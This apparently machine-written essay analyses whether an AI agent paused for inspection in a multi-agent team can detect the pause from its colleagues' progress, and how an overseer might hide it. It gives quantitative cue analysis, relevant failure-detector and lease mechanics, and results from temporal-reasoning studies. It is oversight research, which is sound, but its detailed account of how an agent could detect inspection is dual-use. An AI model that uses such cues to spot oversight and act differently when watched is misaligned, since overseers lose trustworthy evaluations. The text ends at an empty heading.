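# Pausing One AI Agent in a Team: What Colleagues' Progress Reveals and Whether It Can Be Hidden

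## What a pause is for an agent in a team, and what hiding it would mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing a file or sending a message, and reading the results. Several agents can work with people on the same documents and code. Someone who oversees such a team may want to stop one agent, inspect it by examining its records, behaviour or internal state, and then let it carry on. The pause is the period in which the agent takes no steps because someone has stopped it, and it ends when the agent resumes from the same state. The agent's colleagues, meaning every other agent and person in the team, usually keep working during the pause.

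An overseer may want to hide the pause from the agent, for instance to see behaviour that the inspection has not changed. Whether that is possible depends on how the agent receives information.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the usual design of an agent, using the company's programming agent Codex. The program turns a user's request into a prompt, the text that the model will read. The model then generates either a reply or a request to use a tool. If the output is a tool request, the program runs the tool, gives the model the result and queries it again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message and control returns to the user. The program sends each new message together with the conversation so far, so the model rereads that conversation each time. A step is one round of reading, writing and perhaps calling a tool.

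Between steps the model computes nothing. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this the standby state in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. The active state lasts from the arrival of input to the end of generation. They describe two ways a model could infer elapsed time. New input may contain a date or a time, or its length may hint at how long it took to write. The model could also, in principle, time its own generation by multiplying the number of tokens it produces (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) by the seconds per token. Output speed is fairly steady, but input speed varies because a person may think for ten minutes over one line or paste in a long document in a second.

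A paused agent produces no tokens, so it has nothing of its own with which to measure the pause. This is true even if the pause comes mid-sentence, because the next token depends on the tokens before it and the pause adds none. The agent can detect a pause only from input it receives afterward. How well current models use such input needs to be measured, and a model may miss even obvious evidence.

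Some newer agents can take in new input while a step is still running. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) surveys voice assistants that listen while they speak, video systems that watch while they reason, and coding tools that let the user redirect a request already in progress. The paper's own framework runs several streams of generation at once, each writing to its own block of memory and able to read the others as they grow. Such an agent takes in outside input much more often, so a gap of a given length should be easier to notice. The problem that arises in a team can also arise within this single agent. If someone pauses one stream while another keeps running, the paused stream resumes with access to text that the other wrote in the meantime. If all the streams are paused together, the agent is in standby and, like any other agent, depends on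 later input to detect the gap.

### The running example

The calculations use a fixed example team. Agent A works with three other agents, B, C and D, and with two people. A takes a step every 2 minutes. It sees 24 events an hour: 12 messages, 6 document edits and 6 commits (saved changes to the team's code). Six of the 24 events come from the two people. Separately, A's colleagues clear 12 small tasks an hour from a shared queue, which holds 6 tasks when someone pauses A for 40 minutes.

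| | Per hour | Per 2-minute step | Expected during the 40-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Document edits | 6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Commits | 6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All events | 24 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Events that come from the people | 6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Tasks cleared from the queue | 12 | 0.4 | 6 (the queue would run out after 30 minutes) |

The last figure holds if nobody adds tasks in the meantime. A misses 20 steps while it is paused, and the 16 events are its backlog, the messages and changes that pile up for it during the pause.

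### Noticing, measuring and explaining a gap

An agent could do three things with such a backlog, and "detecting a pause" may mean any of them.

The agent could notice a gap, which is an unusually long stretch of outside time between two of its consecutive steps, whatever the cause. It could estimate how long the gap lasted if it had some idea of how fast its colleagues work. Or it could conclude that someone stopped it for an inspection, but the length of a gap carries little information about its cause. An agent can also be delayed because a service goes down, it reaches a usage limit, a test takes an hour to run, or a person goes to lunch before approving a request.

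Suppose, for illustration, that out of every twenty long gaps, twelve come from outages that stop all the agents, seven from slow tools or limits that affect only A, and one from an inspection. If A knows only that it had a long gap, it should put the chance of an inspection at one in twenty. If A then sees that B, C and D kept working throughout, it can rule out the twelve general outages, and the chance rises to one in eight, which is a real increase but far from conclusive. But if a colleague mentions that the overseers had A offline for a review, A learns the reason without having to notice or measure anything.

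An inspector therefore has to decide which of these to prevent. If the worry is that the agent will behave differently because it believes it is being inspected, a gap that it notices but attributes to a slow server does little harm. If the agent already expects inspections, the same gap may be enough to make it wonder whether it was inspected.

### When a pause counts as hidden

The test used throughout is this: a pause is hidden if the agent's local history after it is about as likely without the pause.

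An agent's local history is everything it has received and done, in order. The idea comes from the theory of distributed systems, which studies separate computers or programs that work together by exchanging messages. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define a processor's history as its initial state, the sequence of messages it has sent and received, and, if it has a clock, the clock's readings. Two moments, in the same possible run of the system or in different ones, are indistinguishable to a processor if it has the same view in both. The processor knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one.

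On this definition, A knows that someone paused it only if every possible run that gives it its present history contains a pause. One pause-free run with the same history is enough to defeat the claim. That makes life too easy for the inspector. Sixteen events could, by a freak of timing, arrive within two ordinary minutes, so strictly speaking A would not know, although no sensible reasoner in its position would have much doubt. Halpern and Moses note that one can also treat the set of runs as a probability space, and this gives the more useful version. The quantity that matters is

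P(local history | pause) / P(local history | no pause).

If the ratio is near 1, the history should hardly change the agent's opinion. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a pause by ten. A cue is anything in the history that raises the ratio.

A very short pause is fairly hard for A to detect even if nobody hides it. Suppose someone holds A for only 2 minutes, the length of one step. The gap between two of its steps is then 4 minutes instead of 2, so A can expect 1.6 new events instead of 0.8. If events arrive at random at a steady average rate, a history with k new events is e^(−0.8) × 2^k times as likely with the pause as without it. That factor is 0.45 for no events, 0.90 for one, 1.8 for two and 3.6 for three. If a coin toss had decided whether to pause A, the best rule based on the count alone would be to guess "paused" whenever two or more events have arrived. It would be right 64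 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing blind.

The test depends on what could be concluded from the agent's history, whether or not the agent draws that conclusion. Halpern and Moses state explicitly that, under their definition, a processor can know things it may never have computed. A pause that passes the test therefore stays hidden even from a very capable reasoner with the same history, while a pause that fails it may still go unnoticed by the agent.

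What counts as the history is also somewhat debatable. Halpern and Moses's most demanding version uses the complete record. Another version uses only the processor's current state, so a processor can forget, because two different pasts that lead to the same state become indistinguishable. Language-model agents fall somewhere in between. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex loop includes strategies for managing context, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. An agent that has lost its older messages has also lost its record of how busy the team normally is. But it can often look this up in a log or a message archive, so an inspector does better to assume the complete history.

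### Why order alone cannot reveal a pause

The theory behind the test begins with Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, which defines what it means for one event to come before another when the computers involved share no clock. This definition, the happened-before relation, has three rules. If two events occur in the same process (one running program), the earlier one happened before the later. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. If a happened before b, and b before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

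These rules don't involve durations. Lamport draws each process as a line, its events as dots on that line, and messages as connections between the lines. He then redraws the diagram with the dots spaced differently but in the same order, and points out that without physical clocks there is no way to decide which drawing represents the system better. A pause changes the diagram in the same way, by stretching the distance between two dots on one line.

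Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, turn the same idea into results about what a process can find out. Two runs of a system are isomorphic with respect to a process if that process goes through the same sequence of events in both. A pause adds no event to A's sequence. If it also leaves unchanged what A later receives, then the run with the pause and the run without it are isomorphic with respect to A, and nothing A does can separate them. Chandy and Misra also prove that a process can gain knowledge of a fact that others control only by receiving a message. Sending a message does not help, and neither does internal computation. An agent cannot discover by reflection that an inspector has stopped it. (Asking a tool for the time does count as receiving a message.)

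Even if the colleagues' work does reach A, without further assumptions A still cannot tell from it whether it was paused. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson describe a step much like an agent's, in which a process tries to receive a message, computes, and sends messages. They assume nothing about the processes' relative speeds or how long messages take, and they allow no synchronised clocks. Under those conditions, no process can tell whether another has stopped or is only running very slowly. Lamport had made the same observation about telling a failed process from one that is merely between events.

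Both papers are about a process that watches another one fall silent. A paused agent has the reverse problem. It finds its colleagues far ahead and has to work out whether it was paused or they ran fast. It can't tell without an assumption about speeds, which the process in the papers also lacks. If speeds can be anything, then for every backlog there is a pause-free run in which the colleagues did that much work between two ordinary steps of A.

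A lemma in the paper by Fischer and colleagues applies to inspections. If two sequences of steps have no processes in common, and both can start from the same state of the system, then running them in either order leads to the same final state. So if A's next few steps use only messages that were already waiting when the pause began, it makes no difference to A, or to anyone who examines the final state, whether the colleagues did their forty minutes of work before or after those steps.

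### The agent's own steps as a clock

Real teams do not meet these conditions, because their members work at more or less known speeds. In *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality*, Dan, Manohar and Moses (2017) study systems that have no clocks but have limits on how long things take. In their simplest example, a coordinator sends messages to two workers at the same moment. If one message takes at most 5 minutes and the other at least 15, the worker who receives the slower message knows on its arrival that the other worker got theirs at least 10 minutes ago, even without a clock or any contact between the two. Dan and colleagues add that an action that takes time works like a message from a process to itself, with a shortest and a longest delivery time.

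An agent's step fits that description, so a paused agent can use its own steps to measure time. Suppose A's steps are never more than 3 minutes apart unless something delays it, and B does tasks one at a time, taking at least 5 minutes for each. At one step A sees that B has not started four tasks, and at its next step it sees all four finished. At least 20 minutes have passed, and A can account for at most 3 of them. No run without a gap fits this history, so A knows, in Halpern and Moses's strict sense, that at least 17 minutes are missing. In general, if one colleague finishes n tasks of at least L minutes each while A takes k steps of at most U minutes each, the missing time is at least nL − kU.

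In the running example, the rates are averages, not hard limits, so the same reasoning gives A a likelihood rather than proof. A's history normally contains 0.8 colleague events for each of A's own steps. If that ratio suddenly jumps, either A slowed down or its colleagues sped up, and A can judge which is more plausible because it has some idea of how much its colleagues' pace can vary. A cannot tell from the ratio whether someone stopped it or a tool call took forty minutes.

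Dated messages and clock tools would reveal a pause at once, so hiding one would mean removing them. Even then, the agent could roughly estimate how much time had passed from its colleagues' progress and its own step count.

When speeds are known, an agent can also learn from silence. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) builds on Lamport's suggestion that when messages have a known maximum delay, the absence of a message by the deadline works like a message. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) finds more generally that when time limits are known, influence travels in more complicated patterns than chains of messages. An inspector who only held back A's backlog could therefore replace one cue with another, because A would keep taking steps while its team seemed to have gone quiet for no apparent reason.

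### The observable set

If evidence of a pause always comes from outside the agent, an inspector needs to know its possible sources. The observable set is everything whose changes can reach the agent, directly or through others. In the running example, it includes B, C, D, the two people, the documents, the code, the task queue and any service that reports the time.

The words "through others" matter. Suppose A never reads anything D writes. In the diagram below, time runs from left to right.

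```
D  --d1-------------------------------------------->
       \
        \  test result
         \
B  -------b1-----b2-------------------------------->
                   \
                    \  message, waits in A's inbox
                     \
A  --a1--|......... paused .........|--a2---------->
```

While A is paused, D gets a difficult test to pass (d1). B reads the result (b1) and writes to A that the team has moved on to the next part of the job (b2). A reads the message when it resumes (a2). By Lamport's rules, d1 happened before a2, so news of D's progress has reached A, and A may be able to judge from it how much time has passed. Chandy and Misra show that A can learn something new about D only if a sequence of messages leads from D to A, perhaps through other processes.

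An inspector who stopped only the colleagues that A reads directly would stop B and leave D running. After the pause, B would come back to forty minutes of D's work and probably mention it to A. To find the whole set, the inspector can start from the agent, list everything it reads, then everything those sources read, and continue until the list stops growing.

Message logs are not enough for this. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may well place the second request before the first, because it has no record of the call. The two people in the running example can also talk over lunch, and one of them may write to A afterwards. This complicates any plan to freeze everything that A can observe at one consistent cut (a recorded state in which every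 message that has been received has also been sent), because the system can't pause people or their phone calls.

A change in the observable set doesn't always reveal a particular pause. If D commits a fix and nobody ever acts on it or mentions it to A, the fix doesn't affect A's history. Other changes take time to reach A, so a pause that is hidden at A's first step can still be revealed later. For example, B may not refer to D's test until three hours after A has resumed, and by then the inspector may have concluded that the pause went unnoticed.

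## What colleagues' work and reactions reveal after a pause

When agent A resumes after its 40-minute pause, its next step takes in whatever reached it in the meantime. Much of this consists of marks of time, which are changes that would have happened even if no one had paused A, such as colleagues' commits and document edits. Without the pause, A would have seen these changes a few at a time over twenty steps. Other changes are marks of absence, which exist only because A was silent, such as a message asking whether A is still working or a task of A's that was reassigned to B.

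The distinction matters because an outage can hold up the whole team. Suppose the server that hosts the team's code and messages hangs for 40 minutes. A waits for it to reply, while B, C and D finish work they can't publish. When the server recovers, their work appears all at once, and A finds a backlog, edited documents and a shorter queue, much as it would after a pause. But nobody has asked after A or taken over its work, because everyone was equally out of reach. A reliable record of when each change reached the other agents would let A tell whether it alone had stopped or the whole team had been delayed. Without one, A needs marks of absence to tell the difference, and even these don't reveal why it fell silent.

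| Cue | Kind of mark | What A can take from it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unread messages, edits and commits | Time | A rough length for the gap | A burst of work |
| Work further along than one step allows | Time | A minimum length, if A knows how fast the work can go | A colleague publishes work prepared earlier |
| An empty task queue | Time | A minimum length | Someone moves the tasks elsewhere |
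| A question such as "are you still on this?" | Absence | The sender waited longer than they like to | An impatient sender or a lost reply |
| An expired claim on a task | Absence | A did not renew the claim in time | A failed renewal |
| A's task in someone else's hands | Absence | Somebody stopped counting on A | A change of plan |
| A decision that A would normally have joined | Absence | The discussion opened and closed without A | Nobody thought to ask A |
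| Stalled work wherever others depend on A | Absence | The rest of the team moved and this part could not | The dependent work was hard |
| A hole in A's own record in the shared log | Absence | A length, and whether the others stopped too | A logging fault |

### Estimating the length of a gap from the backlog

The backlog is the easiest of these cues to put numbers on. The calculation treats events as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate. At λ events a minute, the number that arrive in t minutes has an average of λt and a standard deviation of √(λt). An agent that finds N events can therefore estimate

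length of the gap ≈ N / λ, give or take √N / λ.

In the running example, λ is 0.4 events per minute. If A finds 16 events, it estimates a gap of 16 / 0.4 = 40 minutes, with an uncertainty of 4 / 0.4 = 10 minutes. This gap includes the 2 minutes that would have separated A's steps anyway, but that is small compared with the uncertainty. The relative error is 1/√N, so it is smaller for longer pauses. A four-hour pause would leave about 96 events, and A would estimate its length to within about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the 40-minute pause.

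A needs much less evidence to notice a gap than to measure its length. With an average of 0.8 events between steps, 16 or more would occur by chance about six times in 10^16. Working continuously at one step every 2 minutes, A would see this roughly once in six billion years. Exactly 16 events are about 1.6 × 10^14 times as likely with a 40-minute pause as without one.

Those exponents are accurate only if the Poisson model is exactly right. If colleagues release a large batch of work in even one step out of a thousand, the probability of a backlog of 16 without a pause is closer to one in a thousand. The backlog is then weaker evidence of a gap, but still strong.

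Short pauses are harder to detect. A 1-minute pause raises the expected number of events from 0.8 to 1.2. If A raises an alarm whenever it finds three or more events, it will raise a false alarm at just under 5 per cent of ordinary steps and catch the 1-minute pause about 12 per cent of the time. The table shows how this test performs on longer pauses, along with a stricter test that requires at least six events.

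| Pause | Expected events | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 minute | 1.2 | 12% | 0.15% |
| 2 minutes | 1.6 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 5 minutes | 2.8 | 53% | 6.5% |
| 10 minutes | 4.8 | 86% | 35% |
| 20 minutes | 8.8 | 99% | 87% |
| 40 minutes | 16.8 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The looser test suits an agent that has a single step to judge, perhaps because something else made that step look odd. If A applied it to all 30 of its steps each hour, it would raise about 1.4 false alarms an hour, and A would soon have reason to ignore them. The stricter test gives a false alarm only about once in 180 hours of work, but it misses a 10-minute pause two times out of three. If an inspector relies only on the backlog staying within bounds, pauses of up to a few minutes are fairly safe in this team, but pauses of more than 20 minutes are not.

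Splitting a long inspection into many short pauses hides it only partly. Suppose an inspector spreads 30 minutes over 30 steps, pausing A for 1 minute in each. No single step looks unusual, but over all 30 A sees about 36 events instead of the usual 24. A test on the total with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects this excess about 70 per cent of the time, though A might reasonably attribute it to a busy afternoon.

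The task queue is less informative than the backlog because it can run out. A's colleagues empty it about 30 minutes into the pause, give or take 12. If A finds the queue empty, it can conclude that the pause probably lasted around half an hour or more, but it can't set an upper limit, because the queue looks the same after 40 minutes as after a weekend. A queue with 2 tasks left would be more informative, since the 4 missing tasks would suggest a pause of about 20 minutes, give or take 10.

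A list of completed tasks removes the limit if the team maintains one and someone keeps adding tasks. A could then count the 12 tasks an hour along with the 24 other events an hour. It would expect 24 items in 40 minutes instead of 16, which would reduce its uncertainty from 10 minutes to about 8. A gets this improvement only if the items are independent, and they seldom are in a working team.

### What weakens the estimate

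Work tends to arrive in bursts. B finishes a task and within a minute commits the code, edits the design document and sends two messages about it. If every event in the team came in groups of four, A's 16 events would be 4 groups, arriving at 0.1 groups a minute. The estimated pause would still be 40 minutes, but the uncertainty would double to 20 minutes. The chance of four or more groups arriving between two ordinary steps would be about one in 17,600, so A would see that many without a pause about once in 590 hours of work.

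The rate of events also changes with the time of day. The two people produce 6 of the 24 events an hour, so at night only the agents' 18 remain, and 16 events take 53 minutes instead of 40. The error becomes much larger if the agents also stop when nobody is there to approve their work. Suppose that in such a team someone pauses A at half past five on a Friday, the people leave at six and come back at nine on Monday, and A resumes at half past nine. The team has worked for only one hour of the pause, so A finds about 24 events and estimates that the pause lasted one hour, when it lasted 64.

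Summaries remove the message count. If the program that manages A's input replaces sixteen messages with a paragraph on what the team has done, N is 1. A may still be able to work out a minimum length for the pause if the paragraph mentions finished tasks and A knows how quickly a colleague can do them. If A normally receives raw messages, the summary itself can also be a cue that A was paused.

An agent may not know the usual rate, especially if it has just joined the team. If A saw M events in the T minutes before the pause, its estimate of the pause's length is N × T / M, with a relative error of √(1/N + 1/M). After an hour of ordinary work, M is about 24, and the 40-minute estimate has an error of plus or minus 13 minutes. After only ten minutes, M is about 4, and the error is 22 minutes, more than half the estimate.

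If A can see timestamps, it can subtract one from another to get the length of the pause, and doesn't need to estimate it from the backlog. Many shared tools timestamp every entry, so the estimate matters mainly where someone has removed the timestamps or the model never sees them.

### What a returning person looks for

People who share documents face a similar problem whenever they come back to them. According to Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, they first need to know whether anything has changed since they last looked. They may then ask where the changes are, who made them, what they were, how and when they happened, and why. These questions can concern one document, one colleague or a whole workspace. A manager who distrusts a team member, for example, will start with what that person did while the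 manager was away.

A returning person knows they were away and looks for changes, whereas a paused agent would have to infer its absence from the changes. The questions are still a useful checklist for an inspector, because a tool that provides the answers to people will usually provide them to an agent with access to it. The answer to "when" gives the length of the gap directly, and the answer to "who" shows whether the other agents kept working.

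Tam and Greenberg also distinguish outcome history, which shows only the difference between a document's old and new states, from process history, which keeps the steps in between. The distinction matters a lot for the Poisson estimate, which needs a count of edits. If A only compares the design document with the version it last read, the four edits made during the pause appear as one set of differences, but A can count them if it opens the version history.

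People miss changes even when the evidence is in front of them. In the Canadian town of Canmore, developers added a gate across the main road of a planned subdivision. The town's office approved that version without noticing the gate, which was a small detail in a complicated plan with many other changes. It was discovered only after the developers had built it. Users of TeamWave, a program that offered shared virtual rooms, had trouble telling whether anything in a room had changed since their last visit, and resorted to e-mailing each other about changes. So people may well miss edits that nobody mentions, and they are often more likely to learn of an edit from a colleague's message than to notice it themselves. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models overlook changes as people do.

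### How colleagues notice that an agent is silent

Before A can be marked absent, a person or program must notice that it has gone quiet. Chandra and Toueg describe the standard method in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. Every process regularly sends all the others a short message, usually called a heartbeat, to show that it is alive. If B hears nothing from A within a set time, the timeout, B adds A to its list of suspects. If a heartbeat from A arrives later, B removes A from the list and lengthens A's timeout to avoid repeating the mistake.

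Chandra and Toueg describe failure detectors of this kind by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects a process that has crashed, and accuracy limits its suspicions of processes that are still running. Crashed processes never recover in their model, so a paused agent, which does recover, counts as a very slow process, and every suspicion of it is a mistake.

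Suppose A's colleagues suspect it is absent after 10 minutes of silence. A 5-minute pause then leaves no sign of absence in their reactions, while they suspect A for the last 30 minutes of the 40-minute pause. But signs that time has passed accumulate from the first minute. Even a pause shorter than every timeout in the team can therefore show up in the backlog, though A would have trouble telling it from a general delay.

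Each process keeps its own list of suspects, so B may suspect A while C keeps sending A work. After the pause, A could receive an instruction from C and, in the same batch, learn that B has stopped relying on A. The adjusted timeout can also outlast the pause. If B now waits 20 minutes before suspecting A, the next 15-minute pause will draw no reaction from B, even though the previous one might have.

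How much of this A learns depends on what the team does when it suspects that A has crashed. Chandra and Toueg want a wrongly suspected process to be able to carry on correctly. In their example of a broadcast system, it still delivers the same messages in the same order as every other process. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced wrongly suspected processes to crash. A team that worked like Isis would remove A if its pause outlasted the timeout, and A could not then resume.

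Whether B detects the pause also depends on which part of A sends the heartbeat. If the surrounding program sends it without involving the model, the heartbeats will continue when an inspector stops only the model. B's detector would then miss the pause, but anyone who had asked A a question would still be waiting for an answer. A person who is waiting will eventually send a reminder, though not after any fixed timeout.

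### Claims that expire while their holder is stopped

Teams that share files need to stop two members from changing the same thing at once. They usually use a lock, which one member holds while it works. A lock that expires after a set time is called a lease, and it prevents a crashed member from holding the lock forever. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, examines what happens when the holder is only paused.

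His example has two client programs and a storage server. Client 1 takes a lease and then stops for a long time, perhaps because its language runtime is freeing memory, which has sometimes taken several minutes. The lease expires, and Client 2 takes it and writes to the file. When Client 1 resumes, nothing in its own state has changed, so it still acts as the holder and sends its write, which may destroy Client 2's work. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the write.

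The remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time a client takes the lock. Client 1 received 33 and Client 2 received 34. Each write must include its client's number, and the storage server records the highest one it has processed. When Client 1 sends its late write with 33, the server rejects it. The database company Hazelcast documents the same sequence for its locks and explains that the paused client loses its lock because it misses its heartbeats.

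If A is in Client 1's position, fencing can reveal the pause because A's first write fails. Without fencing, A overwrites B's work and at that moment learns nothing about the pause. In a demonstration included with the coordination program etcd, the resumed client receives an error message that its lease version differs from the current one. From this A could work out that its lease has ended and that someone else has since taken the lock. The error doesn't include a duration, but A will receive a new token number if it takes the lock again. If its old token was 33 and its new one is 47, others have taken the lock thirteen times in between, and A can estimate the length of the gap from that count as it would from the backlog.

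A pause can also make old messages misleading. In another of Kleppmann's cases, a client requests a lock and pauses before reading the replies. The replies wait in its computer's network buffers while the lock expires and another client takes it. When the first client resumes, it reads that it has the lock, which was true when the server sent the reply. Similarly, A's backlog could start with a message assigning it a task and end with one reassigning the task to B. If A acts on the first message before reading the rest, its colleagues will have a new reason to ask what it has been doing.

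### What current coding tools do with a silent agent

The multi-agent coding tools of 2026 handle silence in quite different ways, so the same 40-minute pause would leave different marks in each.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one Claude Code session leads and the others are its teammates. They share a task list, and a teammate that finishes a task can claim the next free one. When a teammate finishes and stops, it notifies the lead and includes its final answer. If an error in the connection to the model ends its turn, it notifies the lead of the failure. The teammate itself sends both notices, so a teammate frozen mid-turn would send neither. The documentation describes no heartbeat and no expiry for claimed tasks. Presumably, a frozen teammate's task would stay "in progress" and any tasks that depended on it would stay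 blocked until the lead or the user looked into it.

Anthropic's advice for tasks that appear stuck and teammates that stop early makes it fairly clear how the user and the lead might respond to a pause. The user can check whether the work is done and correct its status by hand, tell the lead to nudge the teammate, or start a replacement. Anthropic also suggests five or six tasks per teammate, partly so that the lead can reassign work if a teammate gets stuck. Each of these actions would leave something for A to find. The nudge would be waiting in A's mailbox, perhaps next to a shutdown request that A never answered. A replacement would appear in the file that lists the team's members, which teammates can read.

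Symphony, an orchestrator from OpenAI, leaves much less time for a pause. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that it watches a project board, keeps an agent running for every active task and restarts any agent that crashes or stalls. It records the time of each agent's last event. By default, it triggers a retry after 5 minutes without activity, according to the how-to site All Things How, and the specification has it check every 30 seconds. A 40-minute pause would therefore trigger a retry within the first six minutes, so an inspector who wants A itself to resume would have to raise the limit first.

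Symphony preserves the working directory between runs, so an agent starting a new attempt would find files it has no record of writing. Kotliarskyi and colleagues also give each attempt a number, which is empty for the first run and 1 or higher for a retry or continuation. The task record used to build the agent's prompt has fields for when the task was created and when it last changed. If the prompt includes those fields, the agent can read the date instead of estimating it.

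Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes several designs that Cursor, which makes a programming editor, tried for running hundreds of agents on one project. At first, the agents claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, though nobody had paused them for inspection. In a team where agents often hold on to claims for no good reason, colleagues will often take over those claims, so if A finds that a colleague has taken over one of its own, that is weak evidence of a pause.

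The company then let agents read freely but made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. A refused write under this rule looks much like a rejected fencing token, but it is a mark of time, because a colleague's edit would have triggered it whether or not A was silent. If all 6 document edits an hour in the running example go to one file, the chance that someone has changed it between two ordinary steps is 18 per cent, rising to 98.5 per cent with a 40-minute pause. One refused write therefore multiplies the odds of a pause by about 5.4.

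Some teams include an agent that watches for others going silent. Gas Town, a system by the programmer Steve Yegge, had one that looked for stuck workers and started their recovery. Willison (2026) quotes Yegge as reporting that the system broke down when he moved it to the model Opus 4.7, so it is now a historical example. Similar watchers are likely to appear in other systems, though, and they would react to a pause even if none of A's ordinary colleagues needed anything from A.

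### Decisions made without the agent, and the hole in its record

The people in the team may leave evidence of the pause that no timeout controls. Suppose they normally ask A before changing the code it looks after. During the pause, one of them sends A a proposal and a reminder, then goes ahead after waiting a quarter of an hour. When A resumes, it finds the proposal, the reminder and the decision in a single batch. Their order shows that someone expected an answer from A and stopped expecting it, and A can see this without knowing any rates.

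Colleagues may also mistake A's silence for agreement. Tam and Greenberg observe that if someone has viewed a change and not objected, colleagues may take this as implicit acceptance. A tool that shows who has read what would prevent the mistake here, since A has not opened the proposal, but it would also reveal A's absence to anyone who looks.

The clearest sign of A's absence is a gap in its own entries in a shared log. If the log has an entry for each step, 20 of A's entries are missing, while its colleagues' entries continue at their normal pace. A can estimate how long the gap lasted from the entries on either side of it, and can see from the other agents' entries whether they stopped too. Because the log is permanent, A may find the gap days later while looking for something else.

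An inspector could fill the gap in the log with invented entries, but A could then find steps there that are missing from its local history. A would be likely to mistake them for its own only if it had lost that part of its history.

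## Whether present language-model agents notice, and how to test one

Anyone who counted the backlog in the running example could detect the 40-minute pause, but it is much less clear whether a present-day agent would count it. No published experiment found so far has paused one member of a working team and tested whether the paused member could tell from its colleagues' progress. Researchers have instead studied what models do with timestamps, how they handle deadlines and how well they estimate durations.

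### Timestamps that models see but rarely use

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents consider elapsed time when deciding whether to repeat a lookup. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock prices, which change by the second. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before that question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people largely agreed.

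Each model's score, the normalized alignment rate, averages two shares: how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50 per cent. The best of 18 models scored just over 55 per cent without timestamps, and none passed 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, including when people saw no need for it. Stating the elapsed time outright, so that the model didn't have to subtract, helped little.

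The reasoning traces that some models write before answering suggest why. In the Qwen3 models, fewer than 4 per cent of these traces contained a timestamp, although every message in the conversation had one. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough guide to how old their information is. If so, such a model might infer that no time had passed after a pause with no backlog, and that a long time had passed if sixteen messages were waiting, even if they had all arrived within a minute. Nobody seems to have tested either case.

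Training changed the results much more than instructions did. A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect, and worked examples helped a few reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, but not most others. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. They trained models on about 65 per cent of the data and tested them on unseen scenarios. Every trained model improved greatly, though none had more than 8 billion parameters. An inspector therefore can't count on agents continuing to ignore elapsed time, because a developer could train the habit out of them for reasons unrelated to inspections.

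A model can also notice that time has passed and still act as if it hadn't. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and saved notes on how to prepare. The user then returned and asked for help planning the evening. The researchers changed only the date of the return and how the agent could learn it. They collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

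When the request did not include the date, the agents reliably checked a clock tool. Some wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, then told the user to prepare for it anyway. The error disappeared only when the researchers stated outright that the date had passed. Agents that avoided the error often assumed that the user had attended, though nothing in the conversation showed this.

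Both mistakes could occur after a pause. Agent A might read a clock, see that 40 minutes have passed and carry on with a task that B has already finished. Or it might notice the gap and settle on an explanation it has no evidence for. So A's behaving as usual after a pause is only weak evidence that it didn't notice.

### Deadlines in minutes and deadlines in turns

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had 4, 5 or 6 minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up time at a rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the limit only at the start, it reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When it also saw the remaining time at every turn, it reached a deal in 97 of 300. When the limit was five to nine turns rather than a length of time, it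 almost always reached a deal.

The model could therefore negotiate, and could plan around a limit on its own turns. It did much worse when it had to convert those turns into minutes, even though it knew the conversion rate. A pause is even harder to detect by this conversion, because it adds minutes but no turns.

However, a reminder at each turn to act with urgency produced more deals than the countdown did, even though it contained no numbers, so lack of information was not the whole problem. The result also varied between models. GPT-4.1 reached a deal 45 per cent of the time without updates and 72 per cent with them, while Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off stayed at about 32 per cent either way.

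### How well models estimate durations

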